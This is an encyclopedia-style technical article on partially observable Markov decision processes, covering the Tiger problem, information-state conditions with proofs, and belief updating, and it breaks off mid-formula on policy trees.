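# Partially observable Markov decision processes: summarising the past when rewards depend on a hidden state

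## Acting while the state behind the rewards is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in a world whose state it cannot see. This hidden state determines the agent's rewards and what happens next. The agent sees only observations that depend on the hidden state, often unreliably. Control engineers and operations researchers developed the model in the 1960s and 1970s for problems such as deciding when to stop a machine and inspect it. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Spaan, 2012) also lists uses in robot navigation, spoken dialogue systems, medical treatment planning and the control of invasive species.

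A single observation is rarely enough to identify the current state, so the agent must also use its history of actions and observations. This history grows with every step, and most of the theory is about how to handle that growth.

### The model

In an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the agent sees the state. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability T(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). It assumes the Markov property, which means that, given the current state and action, earlier states and actions do not help predict the next state or the reward. The agent therefore needs no memory. It can act optimally using a table with one action for each state, at least when the problem has no fixed end.

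A POMDP keeps all of this but hides the state. In the standard definition, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, helped to bring into artificial intelligence, two things join the list: a set of observations, and a probability O(o | s′, a) of receiving observation o when action a has led to state s′. The agent also starts with a known probability for each possible first state. Each step then runs in this order:

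1. The world is in state s, and the agent picks an action a from what it has seen and done so far.
2. The agent earns r(s, a).
3. The world moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a).
4. The agent receives an observation o with probability O(o | s′, a).

The observation thus gives information about the state the world has just entered, while the reward depends on the state it has just left. Some authors put the observation before the state changes. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, notes that this changes the formulas slightly but the two versions are equivalent.

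An observation may fail to identify the state because several states look the same, as two corridors on different floors do to a robot, or because a noisy sensor gives different readings in the same state. The function O covers both cases. A sensor that is right 80% of the time has probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 in its table, and if observations reveal nothing about the state, every state has the same row. The model does not cover ignorance of T, O or r themselves. Computing a good way to act when these are known is called planning, and learning them from experience is a separate and harder problem.

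The history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far, starting with the first action. A policy is a rule that picks an action from the history or a summary of it. The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average. If the problem lasts a fixed number of steps, the total is the plain sum of the rewards. If it has no fixed end, the reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that keeps the sum finite. Kaelbling and colleagues interpret the discounted sum as the expected plain sum in a world that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ.

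A policy may also choose actions at random. This can help a great deal when the agent forgets part of its history. Sinha and Mahajan (2024) point out in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* that it brings no gain when the agent remembers its whole history.

### The Tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate their methods with a small problem that is now a standard example in the field. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. At the start, each arrangement is equally likely. The agent can open either door or listen.

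| Action | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right | Observation that follows | Tiger's next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listen | −1 | −1 | Growl from the correct side with probability 0.85 | Unchanged |
| Open left door | −100 | +10 | Growl from either side with probability 0.5 | Drawn afresh, 50:50 |
| Open right door | +10 | −100 | Growl from either side with probability 0.5 | Drawn afresh, 50:50 |

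The last column means that the problem resets whenever a door opens, and the growl that follows carries no information. Listening is therefore the only source of evidence. The model has no special category for actions that gather information, so it treats listening as an ordinary action with a negative reward. The agent decides whether to listen again by the same calculation it uses for every other choice.

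Opening a door without listening loses 45 on average, since it earns 10 half the time and loses 100 the other half. After one growl from the left, the tiger is there with probability 0.85, so opening the right door earns 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 on average, still much worse than losing 1 by listening again. After two growls from the same side, the probability rises to about 0.97 and opening the other door earns about 6.7 on average. For the version without a fixed end, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best policy is to listen until the growls from one side outnumber those from the other by two. Under the rules in the table, an agent following this policy listens about 2.7 times and earns about 4 per round on average.

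Suppose the agent can use only its most recent observation. With three actions and two possible growls, there are nine fixed rules of this kind. Four of them open a door after either growl, so they never listen and lose 45 a step on average. Another four listen after a growl from one side and open a door after a growl from the other. These lose about 16 a step, which is less only because they open doors less often. The growl that triggers the opening comes eventually wherever the tiger is, so the agent always opens the same door and meets the tiger half the time. Each opened door still loses 45 on average, and listening adds to the loss. The ninth rule, which is the best, always listens and loses 1 a step. Choosing actions at random does not help, because opening a door after a single growl loses at least 6.5 on average.

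The required lead of two growls depends on the sensor's reliability, and with a less reliable sensor the agent needs a longer memory. When Kaelbling and colleagues cut the reliability of listening from 0.85 to 0.65, the agent had to wait for a lead of five.

Actions belong in the history as much as observations do. Spaan reproduces an extreme example that Singh and colleagues devised in 1994, with two states that look identical. In each state, one action gives a reward of r and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −r and leaves it in place. The rewarded action differs between the two states. With r = 1 and γ = 0.9, an agent that saw the state would earn a total discounted reward of 10. An agent that always repeats one action gets −8 at best, because it can earn r only on the first step and gets −r on every later step. Choosing by coin toss gives 0 on average. An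 agent that alternates between the two actions gets at least 8, because it can choose wrongly only on the first step. Since the observations never distinguish the states, this improvement comes entirely from remembering its last action.

### Rewards as evidence

The definition leaves open whether the history includes the rewards, and the answer depends on the application. A reward depends on the hidden state, so an agent that sees its rewards learns something about that state. In *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Izadi and Precup (2005) added rewards to the evidence in several standard test problems and found that planning was faster and the resulting policies were better.

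Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, urge caution about letting a policy use observed rewards. In their view, rewards are a way to rank behaviours and are often available during training but not after deployment, so a policy that relies on seeing them would then fail. An agent that can see its rewards is also solving a different and possibly easier problem than the standard POMDP.

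If the agent sees its rewards, each reward is part of the observation and enters the history. If it does not, the history holds only actions and the other observations, and the agent works with the expected reward given that history. Seeing the rewards makes no difference in the Tiger problem, because listening gives a reward of −1 wherever the tiger is, and the reward for opening a door reveals only where the tiger was before the reset placed it at random again. If the tiger stayed in place instead, opening one door would permanently reveal its position, but only to an agent that sees its rewards.

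### The whole history as the state

There is a way to plan in any POMDP that needs no new ideas. The next history is just the old one with an action and an observation added, so histories satisfy the Markov property automatically, and one can treat the history as the state of an ordinary MDP. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, write out the resulting dynamic program, a calculation that starts from the last step and works backwards. Let Vₖ(h) be the best expected total reward from history h with k steps left, and set V₀(h) = 0. Then

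Qₖ(h, a) = E[r(s, a) | h] + γ Σₒ P(o | h, a) Vₖ₋₁(hao)

Vₖ(h) = maxₐ Qₖ(h, a)

where hao is the history h followed by action a and observation o. The first term is the expected immediate reward of action a given the history. The second averages over the observations that might follow, with the value of the best continuation in each case. For a problem with a fixed end the factor γ can be 1. A policy is optimal exactly when, at every history, it picks an action with the largest Q.

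Three steps of the Tiger problem, with no discounting, illustrate the program. On the last step, if the agent has heard two growls from the same side, the best move is to open the other door, worth about 6.7. If it has heard one growl from each side, the best move is to listen, worth −1. One step earlier, the agent has heard a single growl. Listening again gives a reward of −1 and brings a matching growl with probability 0.745, so it is worth −1 + 0.745 × 6.7 − 0.255 × 1, or about 3.7. Opening a door would be worth −7.5, which is an expected −6.5 for the door and −1 for listening on the final step, when the agent again has no information. At the start, listening is therefore worth about 2.7, compared with −47 for opening a door at random. So the agent listens twice and then opens a door only if the growls agree.

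The calculation is exact, but the number of histories it must cover grows exponentially with the number of steps. Each step of the Tiger problem adds one of three actions and one of two observations, so the full table for these three steps has 1 + 6 + 36 = 43 entries, although only the difference between the numbers of left and right growls since a door last opened matters. Even a problem with two actions and two observations has 4ᵗ histories after t steps, which is about a million after ten steps and a trillion after twenty.

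A problem with no fixed end has no last step to start from, and cutting it off at a distant horizon still leaves too many histories to plan over. With γ = 0.95 and rewards that are never negative, the planner must look about 90 steps ahead before the rewards it ignores fall below 1% of the largest possible total, and there are about 10⁵⁴ histories of that length. The number of histories grows exponentially with length, which Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues (2023), in *The Wasserstein Believer*, give as the reason why remembering everything is generally intractable. An agent that learns from experience also never meets the same history twice within one run, because histories only get longer, so what it learns about one is of no direct use later in the run. Subramanian and colleagues therefore offer the program as a reference for checking better methods, and nobody proposes it as a practical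 method.

### Where the model came from

From the start, researchers looked for a summary shorter than the full history. Monahan traces the study of random processes under incomplete information to Shiryaev and Dynkin, and credits Drake with the first explicit POMDP. According to *Approximation Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs)* (2021), Drake studied how to decode a signal sent over a noisy channel, with the transmitted symbols as the hidden states and the garbled ones as the observations.

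Karl Johan Åström, who worked in automatic control, first issued *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information* (1964) as a technical paper of IBM's Nordic Laboratory. The journal article of the same title, numbered part I (1965), became the usual reference. Subramanian and colleagues credit it with making the subject workable by using the probabilities of the hidden states given the history, now called the belief, as the state of an ordinary MDP. At about the same time, Striebel proved for a wide class of control problems that these probabilities contain all the information needed to make a decision.

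The early applications came from operations research. Smallwood and Sondik, in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), used machine maintenance as their example, and by 1982 Monahan could also cite quality control and internal auditing. Howard had described an MDP as a frog jumping between lily pads. Monahan extended this description by putting fog over the pond and letting the frog gather information about which pad it is on before it jumps. Artificial intelligence researchers took up the model in the 1990s. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, adopted it as a formal basis for planning and found the existing algorithms highly inefficient.

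Computing the belief, as Åström proposed, requires the transition and observation probabilities, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment does not have. The belief also tracks every hidden state, whether or not it matters for reward. Other researchers summarise the history with forecasts of future observations, with only the information that bears on rewards, or with a short memory of recent events, which may lose information. Any of these summaries can replace the history without loss if it preserves the expected reward of each action and is enough to predict its own next value. They differ in what they store, in what the agent must know to compute them, and in how often they meet that standard.

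## When a summary of the past loses nothing

A summary is any function σ of the history, with z = σ(h) for history h. In the Tiger problem, the agent can keep just the lead d, the number of left growls minus the number of right growls since a door last opened. Planning with d gives the same value as planning with everything the agent has heard and done. Subramanian and colleagues explain this with two conditions, which can also be used to identify other summaries with the same property. Researchers mostly judge candidate summaries by these conditions or close variants.

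### Reward sufficiency and self-prediction

The first condition, P1 in the literature, concerns the reward the agent can expect right away. There must be a function r̄ such that, for every history h and action a,

(P1) E[r(s, a) | h] = r̄(σ(h), a)

The left side averages r(s, a) over the hidden states, weighting each by its probability given the history. P1, or reward sufficiency, holds if any two histories with the same summary give the same average for every action.

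The second condition, P2, concerns the next summary z′. For every history h, action a and possible z′,

(P2) P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | σ(h), a)

Given the current summary and the action, the rest of the history does not help predict the next summary. This property, called self-prediction, is the Markov property with the summary in place of the state. A summary with both properties is an information state.

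The lead d in the Tiger problem is an information state. Each left growl multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, and each right growl divides them by the same number, so the probability of each position and the expected rewards depend only on d. This gives P1. Listening moves d up or down by one, with probabilities that depend only on d, and opening a door resets d to 0, which gives P2. Planning with d reduces the three-step calculation from 43 histories to 9 entries: one for the first step, three for the second and five for the third.

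Suppose the agent instead keeps only its last two growls. The sequences left-left-left and right-left-left then have the same summary, though their leads are 3 and 1. Opening the right door earns about 9.4 on average after left-left-left and loses 6.5 after right-left-left. Any function of the last two growls must give the same value for both sequences, so P1 fails.

Neither condition involves a policy. The history already contains the agent's actions, so how the agent chose them adds no information about the hidden state. If a summary violates the conditions, the average reward after it depends on the policy, because the policy determines how often the agent reaches that summary through each of the histories that share it.

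The conditions do not involve a hidden state either. Subramanian and colleagues treat the world as a box that takes in actions and random disturbances and returns observations and rewards. One can therefore ask whether a summary is an information state without specifying the hidden states, which helps when the agent has to learn its summary from data.

### A pair that is easier to check

P2 can be awkward to verify because it involves the distribution of something the designer has made up. It is often easier to check two stronger conditions:

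(P2a) z′ = φ(z, a, o) for some fixed function φ

(P2b) P(o | h, a) = P(o | σ(h), a)

Under P2a, the agent can update its summary from the old summary, the last action and the new observation, without going back to the history. Under P2b, the summary is as good as the full history for forecasting the next observation. Together they imply P2. The probability that the next summary is z′ is the total probability of the observations that lead there:

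P(z′ | h, a) = Σ P(o | h, a), summed over every o with φ(σ(h), a, o) = z′

By P2a, the set of observations in the sum depends on the history only through σ(h). By P2b, the probability of each observation also depends on the history only through σ(h). The sum therefore depends only on σ(h) and a.

Lambrechts (2023), *Learning to Remember the Past by Learning to Predict the Future*, explains intuitively why this is enough. If the summary determines the distribution of the next reward and observation, and the agent can update the summary with that observation, the agent can simulate the whole future from the summary alone. It draws a reward and an observation, updates the summary, and repeats.

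Some memories satisfy P2a by construction. A recurrent neural network does, since it computes its next internal state from the last one and the new input. A Transformer does not, as Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) note in *Bridging State and History Representations*, because it reads the sequence again at each step. Sinha and Mahajan build P2a into their definition of an agent state, the memory that an agent updates step by step, so for them only P1 and P2b remain to be checked. (Readers who compare papers should know that Ni and colleagues attach the labels P2a and P2b the other way round.)

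P2a and P2b are stronger than planning requires. Subramanian and colleagues show this with an MDP whose state has two parts, s₁ and s₂. Each part evolves on its own given the action, the agent sees both, and the reward depends only on s₁. Then s₁ satisfies P1 and P2 but fails P2b, because forecasting the next observation means forecasting s₂ too. For example, s₁ could be the temperature of a room that the agent must heat, and s₂ the picture on a television showing a programme in which each picture depends on the one before. If the television instead showed fresh random static at every step, the current picture would not help forecast the next, and s₁ would satisfy P2b.

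The conditions also assume that the agent always has the same actions available. If the available actions depend on the history, the summary must determine them too. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (Xu, 2026) makes this one of four requirements, alongside counterparts of P1, P2a and P2b. In Xu's setting, the agent does not know which environment it is in, so the requirements must hold in each environment it might be facing.

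### The theorem and its proof

If z is an information state, the agent can plan with z as if it were the visible state of an ordinary MDP. Set V̄₀(z) = 0 and, for k steps left, compute

Q̄ₖ(z, a) = r̄(z, a) + γ Σ P(z′ | z, a) V̄ₖ₋₁(z′), summed over z′

V̄ₖ(z) = maxₐ Q̄ₖ(z, a)

By the theorem, Qₖ(h, a) = Q̄ₖ(σ(h), a) and Vₖ(h) = V̄ₖ(σ(h)) for every history and action, where Qₖ and Vₖ come from the dynamic program on full histories. A policy that picks an action with the largest Q̄ at every summary is therefore optimal among all policies, including those that use the whole history.

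The proof works backwards from the end, one step at a time.

1. With no steps left, both programs give 0, so they agree.
2. Suppose they agree with k − 1 steps left, at every history. By definition, Qₖ(h, a) = E[r(s, a) | h] + γ Σₒ P(o | h, a) Vₖ₋₁(hao).
3. Replace Vₖ₋₁(hao) by V̄ₖ₋₁(σ(hao)), which is the same number by the assumption in step 2.
4. The future term now depends on the observation only through the next summary. Group the observations by the summary they lead to, and the sum becomes Σ P(z′ | h, a) V̄ₖ₋₁(z′) over z′.
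5. By P1, the reward term equals r̄(σ(h), a). By P2, P(z′ | h, a) equals P(z′ | σ(h), a). The right side is now exactly Q̄ₖ(σ(h), a).
6. Since the two programs agree for every action, their maxima agree too, so Vₖ(h) = V̄ₖ(σ(h)). The argument then repeats with k + 1.

Step 5 uses P1 for the current reward and P2 for everything after it. Step 3 requires the agreement to hold at every history that could come next, including those that only a bad action would produce. This is why the conditions cover all histories and actions, not just those that arise under a good policy.

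Subramanian and Mahajan (2019), in *Approximate information state for partially observed systems*, prove by another backward induction that no policy beats the dynamic program on full histories. Suppose that with k − 1 steps left no policy earns more than Vₖ₋₁ from any history. With k steps left, a policy that takes action a after history h earns at most the expected reward of a plus the discounted average of Vₖ₋₁ over the next histories. This sum is Qₖ(h, a) by definition, and it is at most Vₖ(h). A policy earns Vₖ(h) only if it picks a maximising action at h and at every later history it may reach.

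For problems with no fixed end, Subramanian and Mahajan also require r̄ and P(z′ | z, a) to stay the same over time, and assume that rewards lie between 0 and some bound M. By the theorem already proved, the best total over the next n steps is V̄ₙ(σ(h)). Later rewards add between 0 and γⁿM/(1 − γ), so the best total over an unlimited number of steps lies between V̄ₙ(σ(h)) and V̄ₙ(σ(h)) + γⁿM/(1 − γ). As n grows, this gap shrinks to zero and V̄ₙ converges to the only bounded function that satisfies V(z) = maxₐ [r̄(z, a) + γ Σ P(z′ | z, a) V(z′)]. The resulting policy is one fixed rule that maps summaries to actions.

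An information state always exists because the full history satisfies P1 and P2, but the theorem does not limit its size. The practical question is whether a small one exists, which Subramanian and colleagues leave open in general while working through particular models.

The result also implies that the agent should be compared with the best policy based on the history. An agent that saw the hidden state could often earn more than any such policy. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) make this point about tests of learning algorithms in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*. Measuring an algorithm against the optimum for a visible state mixes up losses from poor learning with losses from missing information. They build test problems around an information state, so that the learner could reach the known best score.

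### What happens when one condition is missing

Reward sufficiency alone guarantees only that a summary predicts the immediate reward. In one problem, for example, the agent first sees a cue, red or blue with equal chance. It can stop and collect 0.6, or continue and collect 0 now. If it continues, the next reward is 1 after red and 0 after blue. Rewards are not discounted.

An agent that remembers the cue continues after red and stops after blue, which earns (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8 on average. An empty summary, which is the same for both cues, is enough to predict the first step's expected rewards exactly, because stopping gives a reward of 0.6 and continuing gives 0 after either colour. But an agent with only this summary has to treat red and blue alike. Stopping earns 0.6 and continuing earns 0.5 on average, so it can earn at most 0.6.

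The empty summary violates P1 at the second step, where the reward depends on the colour. Suppose instead that the summary is empty at the first step and equal to the colour at the second, as if the agent could look up the cue after choosing. P1 then holds at both steps, but the agent still earns 0.6 because it learns the colour only after making the choice. P2 fails because, given a red cue and the decision to continue, the next summary is certain to be red, whereas given the empty summary and the same decision, the probability of red is only one half.

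P1 is enough by itself when the agent's actions affect neither the hidden state nor the observations. The best policy is then to choose the action with the largest expected reward at each step, and P1 guarantees that the summary identifies that action. If actions can affect later hidden states or observations, P2 is needed as well.

Conversely, a summary can satisfy P2 but carry no information about rewards. Ni and colleagues point out that a constant summary satisfies P2 trivially, since the next summary is always the same constant. In the Tiger problem, an agent using such a summary could do no better than listen for ever. Agents that learn their summaries can run into this problem, because a neural network trained only to predict its own next summary can reach zero error by giving every history the same one.

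Together the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 immediately if taken after one history, and a step later if taken after another, while every other action gives no reward. A summary that merges the two histories violates P1, but an agent that does not discount future rewards loses nothing by using it. Lambrechts defines a summary as sufficient for optimal control if the best policy that uses only the summary does as well as the best policy that uses the history. This is the weakest possible requirement, but testing it directly means solving the original problem first. Ni and colleagues arrange types of summary in a hierarchy. Summaries that satisfy P1, P2a and P2b also satisfy P1 and P2, and summaries that satisfy P1 and P2 preserve the optimal value of each action. Neither implication holds in reverse.

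### When the summary is the hidden state

In some problems the history reveals the hidden state exactly. The state is then an information state, because the expected reward of action a is r(s, a), with no averaging over possible states, and P2 is the ordinary Markov property.

In the easiest case, the current observation is enough to identify the state, so the agent needs no memory. A robot may receive thousands of different camera images in the same room, but if no image could come from two rooms, each image identifies its room. Such a problem is called a block MDP because its observations divide into blocks, one per state. There may still be very many observations, and an agent that does not know the blocks has to learn them.

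In *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022) study m-step decodable POMDPs, in which the last m observations and the m − 1 actions between them determine the current state, for every sequence that can occur. A block MDP is the case m = 1. For m = 2, suppose a camera shows an object's position x but not its velocity v, and that at each step x rises by v and v rises by the agent's push a. The agent needs the last two images and the push between them to find the current velocity, because the two positions differ by the old velocity and adding the push gives the new one.

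The problem from Singh and colleagues with two identical-looking states is another case, because only the rewarded action changes the state. Action A is rewarded in state 1 and moves the agent to state 2, while action B is rewarded in state 2 and moves it to state 1. So after A the state is always 2, and after B it is always 1. The last action therefore reveals the state from the second step onwards, and an agent that alternates between A and B is rewarded at every step after the first.

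The window of the last m steps is also an information state. The agent updates it by dropping the oldest entry and adding the newest, and because the window determines the hidden state, it determines the expected reward and the probability of each next observation. The agent can therefore plan or learn as in an ordinary MDP without knowing how to decode the state. Efroni and colleagues call the windows megastates. However, there can be as many as OᵐAᵐ⁻¹ of them, with O observations and A actions. Ten observations, four actions and m = 4 allow 640,000 windows, even if the hidden state has only twenty values.

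An agent that can decode the state from a window of recent actions and observations may do better by keeping only the state. The last state, the action and the new observation together determine the next state, because if two next states were possible, the window would be consistent with both and could not determine the state. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) calls this the deterministic filter condition and uses it to cover several tractable classes of problem at once. Under this condition, an agent that has identified the state once can update it exactly at every later step.

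Learning is harder than planning here. Efroni and colleagues prove that when the model is unknown, finding a policy within ε of the best takes on the order of Aᵐ/ε² trials in some m-step decodable problems. With A = 4 actions and m = 10, Aᵐ is about a million.

Interest in short windows came partly from video games. DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, chose its moves from the last four frames. Exact decoding is a strong assumption in other settings. *To Distill or Decide* (2025) reports that attempts to recover the state from recent observations in three locomotion tasks had persistent errors, especially in the early steps. If decoding succeeds only with some probability, the window is no longer an exact information state and a different analysis is needed.

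### Two summaries that exploit the structure of a problem

The belief is an information state for any POMDP. Particular problems often allow something shorter.

One example is a maintenance problem that Subramanian and colleagues take from Eckles (1968). A machine is in one of n conditions, from best to worst, and wears out at random as it runs. Worse conditions make production more expensive. At each step the agent either runs the machine or pays to stop and inspect it. After an inspection, the agent can repair the machine, at a cost that depends on its condition, or replace it at a fixed cost.

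The agent learns nothing between inspections, so two facts summarise the past: the condition s in which it left the machine after the last inspection, repair or replacement, and the time k since then. The chance of each current condition and the expected production cost both follow from s and k, which gives P1. If the agent runs the machine, (s, k) becomes (s, k + 1) with certainty. If it inspects, the chances of each finding depend only on s and k, and k resets. Together these give P2. The argument assumes that the agent does not see the production cost as it accrues. Otherwise it could learn about the machine's condition from the cost, and s and k would no longer be enough to summarise the past.

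In a version with two conditions, a good machine goes bad with probability 0.1 per period and stays bad until it is restored. Production costs 0 per period when the machine is good and 1 when it is bad, and an inspection that restores the machine costs 2 in total. The machine is bad with probability 1 − 0.9ᵏ after k periods without an inspection, so the policy only has to specify how many periods to wait before restoring it. The average cost is lowest, at about 0.54 per period, when the machine is restored every 8 periods. Without inspections, it is close to 1 per period in the long run.

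Subramanian and Mahajan stress another advantage, which is that the agent can keep track of s and k without knowing how fast the machine wears out or what inspection and repair cost. It can therefore learn a policy by trial and error with standard MDP methods, whereas computing the belief requires the wear probabilities from the start.

The other example comes from control engineering, where the hidden state is a vector of numbers such as position and speed. In a linear-Gaussian system, the next state and the observation are linear functions of the current state and the action, plus normally distributed noise. Quadratic costs replace rewards and penalise large deviations and large actions heavily. The information state is x̂, the expected value of the hidden state given the history, and the agent updates it with the Kalman filter, a standard recursive formula.

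In the one-dimensional case, let x′ = x + u + w, where u is the action, and let the agent observe y′ = x′ + n, where w and n are independent noise terms of variance 1. The cost of a step is x² + u². Given the history, x is normally distributed around x̂, and in the long run its variance settles at 0.618. The expected cost of a step is then x̂² + 0.618 + u², which depends on the history only through x̂, so P1 holds. After acting, the agent expects to observe x̂ + u, and its new estimate is x̂ + u plus 0.618 times the difference between the actual and expected observations. That difference has mean 0 and variance 2.618 whatever the history, so the next estimate is normally distributed around x̂ + u with variance 1, and P2 holds.

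The estimate moves exactly as the true state would if the agent could see it, with noise of variance 1. Planning with x̂ is therefore the same problem as planning with a visible x, plus a fixed penalty of 0.618 per step that no action can change. The agent should act as though its estimate were the true state, and it has no reason to gather information because its actions don't affect its uncertainty. The Tiger problem is different because listening reduces the agent's uncertainty and opening a door does not.

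Ouerdane and colleagues describe the summary for linear-Gaussian problems as the mean and the covariance, the matrix that measures how uncertain the estimate is. Subramanian and colleagues list only the mean. Both are right, because the agent can compute the covariance in advance. The mean x̂ would still be an information state if the cost were not quadratic. Together with the known covariance, it would still determine the expected cost, though the best action might no longer be easy to compute.

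Subramanian and colleagues collect further cases. The table lists them with what the agent has to know in order to keep each summary.

| Problem | Summary | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|
| Any POMDP | Full history | Nothing |
| Any POMDP | Belief | Transition and observation probabilities, and the starting probabilities |
| MDP whose state arrives some steps late | Latest state received and the actions taken since that state | The length of the delay |
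| MDP that is unchanged when the state changes sign | Absolute value of the state | That the symmetry holds |
| Machine maintenance | Condition after the last inspection and the time since | Nothing about wear or costs |
| Linear-Gaussian system | Estimate of the state | The linear model and the noise levels |

### How the term developed

The information state comes from two older ideas, state in automata theory and the sufficient statistic in statistics. Subramanian and colleagues describe state in Nerode's 1958 work as whatever one must retain from past inputs to determine all future outputs. A sufficient statistic is a summary of data that keeps everything relevant to a question. Striebel's 1965 paper on sufficient statistics for optimal control applied that idea to problems with a hidden state, assuming a model of how the state evolves.

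Kwakernaak gave the first informal definition of an information state that Subramanian and colleagues found, also in 1965, for control systems that must adapt to unknown conditions. Bohlin gave a formal definition in 1970 for linear systems that move in discrete steps, and Varaiya and Davis (1972) gave one for linear systems in continuous time in *Information states for linear stochastic systems*.

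Witsenhausen's *Some Remarks on the Concept of State* (1976) starts from a system described only by its inputs and outputs. Subramanian and colleagues find in it a hint of the definition they adopt, in which a state must be sufficient for evaluating performance but need not reproduce every output. In the example of the heated room with a television, Nerode's state would have to include the picture on the screen, while an information state can leave it out.

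Researchers used the theorem before anyone wrote it down. Kumar and Varaiya's 1986 textbook defined an information state as a summary with the recursive update P2a, but did not formally show that planning with it is always optimal. Mahajan and Mannan stated the result without proof in 2016, and Subramanian and Mahajan published a proof in 2019.

Some later definitions are stricter. In 2012 Adlakha and colleagues required that the summary also determine the probability of each hidden state. The machine's condition and clock meet this requirement because, together with the wear probabilities, they determine the probability of each possible current condition. The room temperature does not meet it, because it does not determine the picture on the television.

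## Keeping a probability for every hidden state

The oldest way to shorten the history is to keep a belief b, where b(s) is the probability that the world is in hidden state s given everything the agent has observed and done. Åström built his 1965 theory on it, and Spaan credits him along with Stratonovich (1960) and Dynkin (1965). Kaelbling and colleagues argue that a correctly computed belief already contains all the information the agent's past provides about the current state. In a POMDP the past affects the future only through the current state, so the belief is also enough to forecast every later observation and reward under any plan of action. Computing the belief doesn't involve the reward function unless the agent sees its rewards and uses them as evidence, so otherwise the same belief works for any reward function.

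An agent that keeps only the most probable state saves memory and computation, but it can't tell how sure it is. In the Tiger problem, the tiger is more likely to be behind the left door after either one or two growls from the left, but the agent should listen again after one growl and open the right door after two.

### Updating the belief

Suppose the agent has belief b, takes action a and receives observation o. It gets its new belief b′ in two steps. First it works out where the action has probably taken the world, by adding up the ways of reaching each new state s′. Then it multiplies each result by the probability of the observation in that state, and divides by the total so that the new probabilities sum to 1:

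b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

P(o | b, a) = Σₛ′ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The formula follows from Bayes' rule, P(s′ | h, a, o) = P(o | s′, h, a) P(s′ | h, a) / P(o | h, a), and two assumptions of the model. The observation depends only on the new state and the action, so the first factor is O(o | s′, a). The new state depends only on the old state and the action, so the second factor is the sum of T(s′ | s, a) b(s) over s. The agent chose a from its history, so the choice adds no evidence about s and the sum uses b(s) unchanged.

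Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the update with four squares in a row, the third of which is the goal. The agent recognises the goal when it is there, but the other squares look alike. Moving east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, except that a wall at either end keeps it in place. The agent starts on one of the three other squares with equal probability, moves east and does not see the goal. Before it looks, the probabilities of the four squares are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. Not seeing the goal removes the third, and dividing the rest by 0.667 gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, the belief becomes 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now probably in the fourth square, and if so it must have started there and been kept in place by the eastern wall, because it would have seen the goal if it had come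 from the west.

A belief can become less certain over time. In an example that Spaan adapts, a robot moves around a circular corridor of 26 cells with three identical doors, and its sensor distinguishes a door from plain corridor 90% of the time. Seeing one door leaves three likely positions. Seeing another after moving forward nearly determines its position, because of how the doors are spaced. After the next move the robot sees only plain corridor, and its belief spreads out again, because its movements are imprecise and most cells are plain corridor.

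The Tiger problem has two hidden states, so a single number p, the probability that the tiger is on the left, describes the whole belief. Listening does not move the tiger, and after a growl from the left the update is

p′ = 0.85p / (0.85p + 0.15(1 − p))

Starting from p = 0.5, this gives 0.85 after one left growl and 0.97 after two. If the second growl came from the right instead, p would return to 0.5.

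### Why the belief is an information state

Reward sufficiency follows from the definition. Since b(s) is the probability of s given the history,

E[r(s, a) | h] = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a)

and the right side depends on the history only through b. It is also linear in b, which matters later for the value of whole plans. In the Tiger problem, opening the right door earns 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100 on average. This agrees with the −6.5 after one growl and 6.7 after two. Listening always gives −1, so with one decision left, opening the right door is better exactly when p exceeds 0.9. By symmetry, the agent should open the left door when p is below 0.1.

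The update formula gives the next belief from the current belief, the action and the observation (condition P2a). The formula for P(o | b, a) gives the probability of each observation from the current belief and the action (P2b). Together, these imply the self-prediction condition, P2. For example, from p = 0.85, listening leads to 0.97 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.5 with probability 0.255, whatever order of growls led to 0.85.

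The belief is therefore an information state, and the agent can plan as if the belief were the visible state of an MDP. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge that the rewards of this "belief MDP" may look strange, because the agent seems to earn reward just for believing that it is in a good state. They explain that if the agent's model is correct, its beliefs match the true probabilities, so the reward it expects is the true average.

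The proof works for any reward function r. If the rewards in the heated room with a television came to depend on the picture, an agent with a belief about both the temperature and the picture would only have to plan again, while an agent that tracks only the temperature would also have to change its summary.

### Why value is piecewise linear and convex

The belief of an agent with n hidden states ranges over a continuous space of n − 1 dimensions, which looks much harder to plan over than a finite list of states. In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, Smallwood and Sondik showed that with a fixed number of steps left the best achievable value has a simple shape. Kaelbling and colleagues explain it through conditional plans, which they call policy trees. A plan for k steps consists of an action to take now and, for each observation that may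 follow, a plan for the other k − 1 steps. If the world is in state s, a plan that starts with action a is worth

α(s) = r(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Σₒ O(o | s′, a) αₒ(s′)

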